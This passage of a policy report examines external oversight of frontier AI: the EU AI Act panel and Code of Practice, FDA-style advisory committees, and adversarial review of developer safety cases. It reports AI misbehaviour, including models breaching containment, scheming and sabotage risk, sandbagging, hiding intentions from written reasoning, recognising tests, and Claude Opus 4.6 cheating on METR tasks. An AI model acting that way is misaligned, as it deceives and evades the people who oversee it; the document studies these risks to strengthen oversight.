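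Members also work unpaid if they prepare an alert on their own initiative, because the Commission pays only for tasks the AI Office has requested. They therefore have no financial incentive to warn of risks that officials have missed, even though doing so is part of the panel's job.

### What the Code of Practice requires

The Act requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk, but allows them to do so internally. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) has firmer rules on outside evaluation, and developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign in 2025. A developer that doesn't sign has to show compliance another way.

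Signatories agree to have qualified external evaluators, as well as their own staff, test each model for systemic risk. The evaluators must understand the risk being tested, have experience testing models, and be able to keep information secure. They must not depend on the developer financially or operationally, or let it control their conclusions.

The Code states that evaluators should get enough computing power and time, and gives 20 business days as suitable for most tests. Where appropriate, they should also get the model's written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers must not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without permission. These terms address several problems that METR and AISI met, including short deadlines and model refusals.

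After release, signatories also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models. They promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication of findings for more than 30 business days.

The developer still decides whether its model has crossed a risk threshold. It defines measurable risk tiers, adds a safety margin and judges whether the risk is acceptable. It then sends the AI Office a Model Report with a detailed justification, the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, its test results, and at least five random samples from each relevant test. METR had to negotiate for this kind of material. But the report is not due until the model reaches the market, and the AI Office can allow a delay of up to 15 business days if it receives an interim version. The Code therefore gives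 the AI Office a good basis for review but no routine power to approve a model before release.

### Two exceptions

A developer can skip external evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the risk. The new model must score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. There must be no known difference between the two models that could be expected to make the new one materially more dangerous.

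This exception makes sense for a small update, since evaluators are scarce and repeating a month of tests on a nearly identical model would waste their time. But it could also let a much stronger model avoid external testing in two ways. A developer could release a series of models, each only slightly stronger than its reference, until the latest was much stronger than any that outsiders had tested. Saturated benchmarks could also hide a large improvement. If the old and new models both score 100%, the new one has not scored higher, even if it is much more capable.

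The reference model may not have been externally evaluated either. A model released before the Code was published in July 2025 can qualify as a reference model if the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

The Code guards against abuse of this exception by requiring state-of-the-art benchmarks, a wide enough safety margin, and a justification in the Model Report. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped. These safeguards depend heavily on the AI Office, because a developer using the exception doesn't have to publish even a summary of its Model Report. A simple improvement would be to compare every new model with the last one that outsiders evaluated.

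The other exception applies when a developer looks for a qualified evaluator and fails to appoint one. Under the Code, the developer should search early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify any evaluators it identifies. The exception is reasonable because there are so few evaluators. But the developer writes the call, sets the terms and judges the applicants, so it could offer too little money or time and then truthfully report that nobody suitable had accepted.

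A developer that uses this exception must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and must justify itself to the AI Office. The AI Office could make the exception harder to use by asking to see the terms the developer offered and the applications it rejected.

The European Commission is also planning a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence, which it describes in *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October 2026. Experts from 19 organisations discussed a proposal at a workshop in July. If several evaluators had good scores and available staff, a developer would struggle to claim that it couldn't find a suitable one. According to the Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), the workshop did not cover requirements for panel members or for experts appointed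 under Article 92.

### The first months of enforcement

The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models. It then contributed questions to the information requests that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the AI Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) cites a report that the Commission also asked about signs that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

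Through these questions, the panel's expertise reached developers by a legal channel within months of its appointment, but the questions don't yet amount to a review of a threshold decision. The Commission has not published the answers, and its account of the panel's meeting on 23 November mentions no qualified alert and no evaluation under Article 92. An alert could exist without the public knowing, since the regulation does not expressly require the AI Office to publish alerts. At that meeting, the AI Office briefed members on its "first enforcement actions", while the panel was still deciding the scope of its initial work on evaluations and particular risks.

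The AI Office has also sought outside help with testing. In 2025 it advertised contracts worth about €9 million for technical assistance on AI safety, including work on chemical, biological and hacking risks. In November 2026 it asked experts for advice on embedded evaluations, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* for a further workshop.

The EU has postponed some of the Act's other rules. Uuk reports that certain users of high-risk AI systems will have a duty to assess effects on fundamental rights starting in December 2027, instead of August 2026, the date in the original Act. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models still began on schedule.

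Uuk describes an open letter from three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories urge the EU to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about computing power and test results, because the most demanding obligations depend on what developers declare about themselves.

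### Expertise, access and independence

The panel has plenty of expertise, but its members serve part-time and the AI Office has to do most of the daily work. The Code's drafters praised the AI Office's staff but said there were far too few of them. They backed a proposal for 100 people in the office's AI safety unit and 200 across the team implementing the Act. They also recommended copying AISI's recruitment methods, including higher pay, faster hiring and approaching leading researchers directly.

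The EU's design is the strongest so far for securing access, because a developer that refuses risks a fine. It has two notable gaps. The Act mainly covers models placed on the EU market, so the Commission's authority is less certain over models used only inside a company, where much of the danger from automated AI research would first appear. The Code also lets developers remove information from a Model Report when national security law requires it, so an American company might be unable to show the AI Office the results of a classified test of its model for nuclear risks.

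The panel is better protected from developers than from the Commission. The Commission appoints its members and chair, assigns and pays for its official tasks, and helps run its secretariat. The Act forbids members to take instructions from anyone, and most have careers elsewhere, which makes it easier for them to challenge the Commission. But the Commission also promotes European AI companies and negotiates with the American government, and either role could make it reluctant to act on a warning from the panel. Publishing each alert, with confidential details removed and the AI Office's reasons for its response attached, would make that reluctance much easier to see.

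## Expert advisory committees on the FDA model

Before it decides on some new drugs, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks outside experts to question the company's evidence in public, and it records how each expert voted. The EU's scientific panel, by contrast, does most of its work in private. An AI committee similar to the FDA's would hear a developer defend its claim that a model has not crossed a risk threshold, hear government staff criticise that claim, and vote on whether the evidence was good enough.

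### How a drug committee works

A company that wants to sell a new drug gives the FDA its trial data, and the agency's staff analyse the data themselves. According to the FDA, the head of the division reviewing the drug usually decides whether to consult an advisory committee. The agency announces any committee meeting at least 15 days ahead.

The company and the FDA's staff normally each write a briefing paper about the same data. The FDA generally publishes the papers at least two business days before the meeting. A company can ask to keep trade secrets out of them, but it has to justify the request in detail and the FDA decides, as the law firm McGuireWoods explained in *New FDA Advisory Committee Guidelines* (2008).

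At the meeting, both sides present their analyses and answer members' questions, and members of the public can speak. The committee then discusses and votes on questions the FDA has written. Under the FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008), the questions should not be leading or contain double negatives. Members vote simultaneously, because people who vote in turn may follow earlier votes. An official then reads out each member's name and vote, and members can explain their reasons. The FDA considers the result but doesn't have to follow it.

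### Members and conflicts of interest

A committee usually has nine standing members, mostly doctors, statisticians and other scientists, who serve for up to four years. The FDA can add temporary members who know the disease or drug under review. Most committees also include a consumer representative, and many meetings include a patient. Anyone can nominate a member. The health secretary and the FDA commissioner can also appoint people themselves, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors.

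Before a meeting, committee members fill in a confidential form about their investments, contracts, grants and other relevant ties, including some of their family's. If the FDA finds a financial conflict, it can exclude the member or grant a waiver, for example because the committee needs that person's expertise. It must publish the reasons for a waiver and the size of the financial interest at least 15 days before the meeting. A tie that only makes a member look partial requires a separate authorisation, which the FDA doesn't publish.

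GAO counted 496 invitations to 17 meetings about opioids and similar drugs between 2018 and 2025. The invitations led to 15 recusals, one waiver and seven authorisations. The FDA withdrew its public guidance on how it judges financial conflicts in 2019 and had not replaced it by March 2026, so outsiders can't tell whether it treats members consistently.

The form can also miss indirect ties. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) covers 234 voting meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies. At about 11%, the group took money from the company whose drug was under review.

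Appointments can matter more than any of these rules. In July 2026 a committee considered four peptides, small protein-like molecules that wellness influencers promote, which the FDA had restricted three years earlier over safety concerns. *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) reported that a narrow majority voted to let specialised pharmacies make them, despite a lack of substantive evidence that they were safe or worked. A few different appointments could have reversed the result. *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals* (Perrone, 2026) reported that the members included peptide promoters, and RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reported that the agency's own staff had raised concerns about conflicts before the meeting.

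### How often the FDA follows the vote

Two large studies found that the FDA usually follows its committees, but the studies seem to disagree about what happens when it doesn't. In *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) examined 376 voting meetings on drugs, devices and other medical products from 2008 to 2015. The FDA departed from the recommendation 22% of the time, and in three quarters of those cases it was stricter than the committee.

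Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined all 409 meetings of the human drug committees from 2010 to 2021. The FDA followed 262 (88%) of the 298 votes they could compare with its actions. When it did not follow a vote, it was usually more lenient than the committee.

Most of the apparent conflict comes from how long the researchers waited. Zhang and colleagues looked at what the FDA had done within a year of the vote, while Daval and colleagues followed each case until November 2022. The figures that Daval and colleagues give for new drugs show how much the wait matters:

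| Disagreement over a new drug | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Committee in favour, drug not approved | 22 of 149 | 5 of 147 |
| Committee against, drug approved | 8 of 66 | 20 of 60 |

The FDA often delays a drug that its advisers supported and approves it later. It also approves some drugs years after a negative vote, and in many of these cases new evidence may have appeared since the vote. Such an approval isn't the same as overruling the committee, but the FDA rarely asked its advisers to review the new evidence.

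Safety decisions about products already on the market are a closer parallel to decisions about an AI model already in use. Zhang and colleagues found that after 12 of 27 meetings about safety measures, such as new warnings or withdrawing a product, the FDA did less within a year than the committee had recommended (reported in Brennan 2019, *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*). Daval and colleagues found that the FDA's actions agreed with 23 of 26 committee votes on drug safety, but they generally allowed the FDA more time to act. A year is a long time to wait for a warning about an AI model, because its developer may have replaced it by then.

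An 88% agreement rate between the FDA and its committees doesn't prove that the committees have much influence. Their arguments may convince the FDA, but members may also be good at predicting what the agency already plans to do, or the agency may arrange meetings to get the answer it wants. The FDA also chooses which drugs to refer, and the number of meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. An AI committee would be harder to avoid if the law required a meeting whenever a developer claimed that a model fell just short of a threshold.

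### Financial ties and votes

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) is the largest study of members' financial ties, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members from 1997 to 2011. Compared with members who had no ties, members with a financial interest only in the company seeking approval had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favor. Members who sat on an advisory board only for that company had 4.97 times the odds. There was no detectable difference in voting between members with ties to both the company and its competitors and members with no ties.

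If 60% of members without ties supported a company, an odds ratio of 1.49 would imply support of about 69% among members with an interest only in that company. A ratio of 4.97 would imply about 88%. The study can't show that money changed anyone's mind, because a company may invite people who already think well of its drug onto its board.

*Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* reports weaker evidence of bias. Members with conflicts were slightly more likely to vote for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, but less likely to under a broader one. Characteristics such as members' level of expertise explained votes better than money did. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016) points out that ties to industry may go along with expertise, so excluding everyone with ties could also exclude some of the best critics.

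For an AI committee, the sensible rule is to exclude people who are paid by, or own shares in, only the developer under review, and to be more flexible about people who have worked with several developers. Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Conflict Of Interest Waivers Get Support From Study* describes an FDA-commissioned analysis that found that committees free of conflicts would be expensive and might be unfeasible in some fields. Frontier AI is probably one of those fields, and this rule would leave more candidates than a complete ban.

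### Aducanumab

In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials of aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, because an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. When Biogen later analysed more complete data, it found that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined more slowly than patients on a placebo. The other trial showed no benefit.

In November 2020 the FDA asked its committee on nervous-system drugs whether the successful trial could reasonably count as primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten members said no, one was uncertain and nobody said yes.

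The FDA approved aducanumab the following June anyway, because the drug cleared amyloid plaques from patients' brains and the agency considered this reasonably likely to help them. It had not asked the committee to vote on whether clearing plaques would help. Three committee members resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, who later co-wrote the study by Daval and colleagues. Biogen discontinued the drug in 2024.

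The FDA was free to depart from the committee's vote. The worse problem was that it changed its argument after the only public test of it. The committee had voted only on the evidence for inferring that the drug works from patients' slower decline. The FDA instead inferred that the drug would help from the shrinking of the plaques, which is a different step in a validity argument. An AI regulator could do the same by accepting a rule-out claim on new grounds after a panel had rejected the test scores. A rule could require the regulator to put the new grounds to the panel before relying on them.

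Another problem was that the FDA and Biogen wrote a joint briefing document. Members also received a separate review in which the FDA's statistician disagreed with the document's favourable reading of the data. CSPI (2024), a consumer group, argued in testimony to the FDA that the agency's presentation and the company's should be independent. Without a separate analysis, a committee has to look for a company's mistakes using only the company's account.

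### Proposals for AI

Calls for an "FDA for AI" have mostly concerned the agency's power to keep a product off the market, not its advisory committees. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* begins its argument with a poisonous medicine that killed patients in 1937, when no law required companies to show that a drug was safe. Congress passed such a law the next year. The essay credits the FDA with building public trust as well as preventing harm.

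*Certified Safe* (2024) also favours seriously considering approval before release, but recommends building several of the necessary foundations first. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* calls for mandatory vetting of the most powerful models, as with cars, medicines and nuclear power, and would bar the release of any model that failed.

The reasoning most favourable to committees comes from AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?* (2024), which summarises a discussion among experts. They considered "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor, but saw the FDA as a powerful example of how to design regulation that produces information, which is badly needed in AI because so much of its development is hidden. A public committee is good at producing information because a developer that has to answer informed critics has a reason to run the tests they are likely to ask about.

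Some newer American proposals would assign the review to other bodies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* discusses a plan by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an industry-funded body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release to be tested for hacking, biological and deceptive abilities. Such a body could appoint an expert committee to examine the results, though it would need protection from the companies funding it.

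Opponents worry most about delay. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* gives the example of the heart drug propranolol, which the FDA approved in 1968, three years after patients in Europe could get it, and didn't approve for high blood pressure until 1978. The essay cites estimates that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year. This is a strong objection to making every release wait for approval, but it applies less to an advisory committee, which could review models during limited release or review only the claims closest to a threshold.

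### Three questions about a rule-out claim

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b in 2025 is a good case to imagine before a committee. OpenAI had retrained the model to be dangerous in biology and argued that it still fell short of the High threshold. A panel could vote on three questions:

1. Did the testers bring out close to the full biological ability that a capable attacker could get from this model?
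2. Do the test results give a reliable estimate of how much the model would help a beginner in a real laboratory?
3. Has OpenAI shown that the model is below its High threshold?

The developer could learn from separate votes what to fix. If most members voted no on the testing question, OpenAI would need better elicitation. If they accepted the testing but doubted that it applied to a real laboratory, more elicitation would not help, and OpenAI would need a trial with beginners. A member could also doubt the testing but accept the conclusion because of other evidence, as METR did with Claude Opus 4.6. That member should have to say what the evidence was.

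The wording of the voting question decides who bears the burden of proof. A member who finds the evidence thin could vote no on both "Has OpenAI shown that the model is below the threshold?" and "Is the model above the threshold?", but a no on the second would sound reassuring. Members could also give a probability with each vote, since a yes can mean anything from 51% to near certainty. *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members* raises a similar concern that votes on cancer drugs may not capture members' uncertainty.

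The panel would need a paper from the developer containing:

- the exact version of the model, and the threshold with the scores set in advance for crossing it;
- every relevant test the developer ran, including those it left out of its argument;
- the prompts, tools, attempts, computing power and further training it used, and how often the model refused;
- a random sample of full transcripts, and the human results it used for comparison.

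Government staff would write a second paper after analysing the same records and, ideally, rerunning some of the tests. In it, they should list each disagreement with the developer and explain how much it matters. In the real case, OpenAI didn't disclose its criteria for High, so no panel could have answered the question about the threshold.

Members would also need time to read this material. Public Citizen's *Comments at the FDA's Public Meeting* asked the FDA to publish its papers five to seven business days before a meeting instead of two. Transcripts of AI agents can be far longer than a drug company's summary.

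### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Drug trials follow established methods, such as comparing patients who get the drug with patients who don't and choosing the main measure of success in advance. AI has no agreed equivalent, so a panel could easily spend its meeting arguing about what counts as a good test. In a review of one of OpenAI's policy proposals, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) noted that the proposal specified measurement methods, threshold definitions and assessor institutions much less fully than other parts of the plan.

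But committees can help settle that argument. At 82 of the 409 meetings that Daval and colleagues studied, members did not vote on a regulatory action and instead discussed matters such as study design. Before reviewing any particular model, an AI panel could similarly agree on what a convincing test of biological or hacking ability requires.

Speed is a harder problem. Half of the new drugs that the FDA approved after a positive vote took more than 74 days to go from the vote to approval. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra and released the model less than four weeks later. A committee that met every few months would often discuss a model that its developer had already replaced.

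A standing panel could work faster, because its members would already have passed conflict checks and signed confidentiality agreements. It could follow the FDA's mix of permanent and temporary members, which Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*. Permanent members would know the developers' earlier arguments, and temporary members, such as a virologist or a hacking specialist, could join when a claim required their expertise. The panel should state in its verdict which changes to the model or its tools would require a new review.

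Confidentiality would limit how public the process could be. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about its research, and publishing details of a biological test could help an attacker. The FDA rarely faces this problem. Only two of the 409 drug meetings were closed to the public. An AI panel would need to meet in closed session much more often, then publish its vote and each member's reasons with only the dangerous or commercially sensitive details removed. The FDA's rule on trade secrets is worth copying because it gives the agency, not the company, the final say on what to remove. For claims about nuclear weapons, panel members would need security clearances and the panel could publish very little.

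The most serious gap is the lack of an agency with the full data. A drug committee depends on FDA staff who have spent months with the trial results and can tell members what the company left out. A panel attached to the US testing centre CAISSI, formerly called CAISI, would often hear only the developer's side, because developers choose what to share with the centre. The EU's AI Office is better placed because it can demand the evidence. Until a US agency has similar powers, a committee could review the quality of a developer's argument but would do less to uncover evidence the developer hadn't mentioned.

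### A fast review by cryptographers

Outside experts can work quickly when they have the right evidence. On 16 November 2026, Anthropic shared mathematical results on lattice cryptography, which protects data against future quantum computers, with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) describes the group as a newly formed panel of 21 experts.

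Two weeks later, the group published *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). It found that Anthropic's new attack would need vastly more computation to break the current US standards than earlier attacks, which were already far beyond practical reach. It expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to keep switching to the new standards.

The panel assessed a danger to encryption, not whether any AI model had crossed a risk threshold. Its task was also easier in one important way, because specialists can check a mathematical result without access to the model or the developer's records. To judge what a model *cannot* do, they would need to know how hard someone had tried to get the model to do it. The Cryptography Incident Review Group asked AI companies for that kind of information about their encryption research: what they had tried, which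 systems had resisted attack, and how much effort they had put into each.

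## Adversarial review of safety cases

An adversarial reviewer starts out opposed to the developer's argument, unlike a member of an FDA committee, who can vote for or against a drug. The reviewer looks for where the argument fails and keeps pressing until the developer repairs it or claims less.

The developer usually presents its argument as a safety case. Britain's nuclear industry has used safety cases since 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and engineers in aviation, rail and offshore oil have since adopted them. A safety case consists of claims about the system; evidence, such as test results, records or expert opinion; and arguments that the evidence is good enough to support the claims.

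### A safety case for a rule-out claim

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model cannot do serious harm through hacking, even with no safeguards. The paper calls this an inability argument, which is a rule-out claim with every step written down.

The developer starts from the broad claim that the model poses no unacceptable hacking risk. To support it, the developer can split a claim into smaller ones, such as one for each way an attacker might use the model. It can also replace a claim about the world with a claim about a test. In the template, one claim about the world is that the model can't make a technical person with no hacking expertise as effective as an apprentice hacker at attacking critical infrastructure. The developer replaces this with the claim that the model scores below an apprentice's level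 on a set of hacking puzzles.

Each step in the argument depends on a further claim, such as that the smaller claims cover everything or that the puzzles resemble real attacks. These claims are easy to overlook, so a critic should examine them first. Goemans and colleagues assume some of them without argument.

They also list defeaters, the specific reasons to doubt a step. Four of them show how the doubts are spread through the argument:

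| What the developer claims | Defeater | Suggested answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It has examined the relevant kinds of attack | Some methods of attack are secret | Work with national cybersecurity authorities |
| The puzzles are a fair stand-in for real attacks | Commercial pressure may lead testers to choose puzzles the model does badly on | Have outsiders validate the choice |
| The testers brought out the model's full ability | Some attackers have better training data than the testers | Set the threshold cautiously low |
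| It will take the model offline if a new kind of attack appears | Developers have strong reasons not to withdraw a product | None given |

The template states that models in 2024 were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging, which few evaluators would now take for granted about current models. OpenAI also couldn't make the template's argument for Astra, because Astra met OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking. But the structure still works for weaker models and other dangers.

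### One defeater, worked through

The invented developer's model solved 12 of 40 hacking exercises, below the threshold of 20. The developer might claim that the model can't help anyone without expertise reach the level of an apprentice hacker.

The reviewer disputes the claim about elicitation. The developer retrained the model on a few public examples of attacks before testing it, but an attacker with a private collection of software flaws could retrain it better. The score of 12 may therefore be too low.

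The developer collects better examples, retrains the model and tests it again. This time it solves 15. That is still below 20, but the 95% confidence interval now runs from about 24% to 53%. Because that range includes the 50% threshold, the new result weakens the developer's case that the model is below it.

The company could set more exercises to narrow the interval, but instead it weakens the claim to cover only people who use the model through its website and can't retrain it. The reviewer accepts that this deals with the private collection, but notes that a thief who copied the model could still retrain it. The safety case now depends on the company's security, which needs its own evidence.

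The reviewer could also object that clever prompting might recover some of the ability that retraining brought out. The main difficulty with adversarial review is that such objections have no natural end.

### Why someone should argue against the developer

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the fleet not long before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and he reminded engineers that safety cases "are about managing risk, not assuming safety". *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes his verdict that the Nimrod safety case was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers".

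The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had failed to read BAE's reports or otherwise check the work. Its independence did not help because nobody there was trying to find the fault. An engineer assigned to work out how a Nimrod could catch fire would have been more likely to notice that fuel could reach a very hot pipe.

In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), an email discussion among safety engineers, Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, argued against regulating by safety cases in the United States. She thinks the method itself leads to confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and reviewers take on their mindset. She would prefer detailed rules based on past accidents, and she doubts that regulators could ever have enough expertise to judge each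 argument separately.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who research safety cases, accept part of this criticism. They consider the risk of confirmation bias credible, but reject some other criticisms that they say rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only write the case at the end of a project. Hobbs (2015) goes further in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reporting research that suggests a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce.

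Leveson's evidence about results is weaker. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* picks out her statement that some industries using safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Drilling at sea is dangerous under any system of regulation, so the comparison can't show that safety cases are to blame. In the same email discussion, Peter Ladkin asked why, if the bias is so serious, it doesn't badly affect the engineers who check civil aircraft designs.

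Leveson's preferred remedy also suits AI poorly. Aviation regulators can base rules on decades of crashes, while AI developers are making claims about catastrophes that haven't happened. If regulators have to rely on arguments for now, the sensible response to her criticism is to assign someone to look for flaws in those arguments.

A neutral reviewer, even a careful one, is a poor substitute for an adversarial one, who has a reason to look for risks the safety case omits. Given a safety case that describes nine ways a model could cause a disaster, a neutral reviewer will tend to check only those nine.

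### Six critics and a Google DeepMind safety case

The fullest public test of this approach was on a safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025. DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. The model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and basic awareness of its own situation, and DeepMind's tests suggested that it lacked them.

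*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes a review in which six reviewers spent about a day a week on the safety case for three months. Following Leveson's advice, they tried to show that the model was not safe to deploy.

Their strongest objection was to the claim that severe harm requires great stealth. DeepMind had supported that claim by arguing that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. But in July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, though nobody had hidden anything. A model with permission to make one important change might likewise cause severe harm without hiding anything.

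Their other example is less convincing, and it shows that critics' arguments need checking too. In 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The reviewers had defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, or a large number of deaths or injuries, so Knight Capital's loss doesn't meet their own standard.

The reviewers also found that DeepMind had left important terms undefined. It hadn't said what counted as severe harm, or whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They thought the test results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did badly at the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. Most of the doubt was about what Kane calls extrapolation.

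The gaps on this list are easy to overstate, because the reviewers judged the safety case by the standard for a release decision without knowing whether DeepMind had used it for one or had meant it as research. They also praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument, and said the gaps reflected the state of the whole field.

The review also gives some evidence about who can spot faults. Each member first read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts. Together, these notes already contained many of the problems the team later developed, and members with more experience of AI, testing and safety engineering found more of them. The evidence is thin, with only six people and no comparison group, but it suggests that telling reviewers to be hostile does not make up for a lack of subject knowledge.

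Nobody seems to know what share of the faults in a safety case a typical reviewer catches. One could find out by planting known errors in a safety case and counting how many the reviewers report. Anthropic has tested its model audits in a similar way, by training three versions of an internal model to be saboteurs and checking whether the audits exposed them.

### The reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports

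Anthropic has had two critics review its own arguments at the same time. In October 2025 it published a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would commit sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes by itself and contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic rated the risk as very low but not negligible, arguing that the model was unreliable at complex tasks, couldn't dependably hide what it was doing during them, and probably had no consistent dangerous goals.

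Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team reviewed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) internally, and METR reviewed it externally. According to an Anthropic speaker in the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the internal reviewers had the same information as the report team, checked its facts, redid much of the analysis and wrote a critique. They disagreed with some of the framing but agreed with the conclusion. The report summarises both reviews as agreeing with its assessment of the level of risk while doubting some of the arguments and evidence.

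METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) questioned Anthropic's argument that a model with a hidden motive would probably reveal it in its written reasoning. METR replied that a model might act on such a motive without writing anything down, especially if training had discouraged it from revealing bad intentions. For the same reason, METR thought Anthropic was too confident that the model hadn't recognised its safety tests as tests. METR also objected that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, such as tampering with the data used to train later models.

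Anthropic revised the report several times. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor issues and six significant ones. The final version listed nine minor issues and three significant ones, some of them new.

The most valuable change came from a follow-up question. METR had sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, including that training had not pushed the model to keep harmful thoughts out of its written reasoning. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. Anthropic rewrote parts of the report and stated there that it had moved away from this kind of training in newer models. A reader who accepted the first answer or saw only the finished document would have missed the problem.

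In this case, adversarial review contributed to a change in how Anthropic trained its models, which also helps to answer a general worry about safety cases. MIT Energy Initiative's *risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes workplaces where people write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and do little to make it safe, and adversarial review could easily add to that paperwork.

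METR still had to take much of Anthropic's information on trust. It couldn't verify the company's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, although the comparison with those models was part of the argument. It wanted to check Anthropic's answers on its list by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but interviewed only one before it finished. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's. METR couldn't publish the answers.

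The stakes were also low. Anthropic had already decided that Opus 4 was below the threshold that would have required such an argument, so a harsh review would not have delayed anything.

The second exercise began in February 2026, when METR received Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, partly because the model's public use had been uneventful.

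METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) raised two main objections. The first was that Anthropic's tests for bad intentions might reveal little if the model could recognise them as tests. METR had also seen misbehaviour that those tests missed, including 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's own tasks, compared with five for the previous model. METR warned that it hadn't run or checked the two models' tests in the same way. The second objection was that Anthropic offered little evidence of what the model couldn't do beyond the survey of 16 staff.

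Anthropic revised the report, and METR reviewed it again in March. METR no longer raised two significant issues and six minor ones from its earlier review. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic had considered only one stage of training as a likely source of dangerous goals, although METR said other stages could also produce them. METR moved from "Mostly agree" to "Agree" on the claim that Anthropic's training was relatively unlikely to produce such goals. It remained "Uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from Anthropic's tests.

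METR also noticed that a condition from the 2025 report was missing and wanted it put back. Anthropic's conclusion about future models depended partly on no other major AI developer using Claude on a large scale, because another developer's safeguards might be weaker. A reviewer who had never seen the earlier report could easily have overlooked the omission.

METR changed its position on some objections for reasons the public can't examine. It withdrew one about the model's greater willingness to help with safety research after Anthropic privately explained the cause. It downgraded another after learning that Anthropic had looked over the training tasks that an automated check had failed to process, about 4% of the total. METR labelled these cases clearly. It advises people to read its February review, which covers the report as METR first received it. That is good advice, because a finished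 safety case omits the objections its author has already answered, and those are often the best guide to where the author was careless.

Neither critic was told to argue that Claude was dangerous, and both agreed with Anthropic, so these reviews were milder than the one DeepMind's safety case received. In August 2026, after these reviews, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk for newer models from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

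### When an argument has survived

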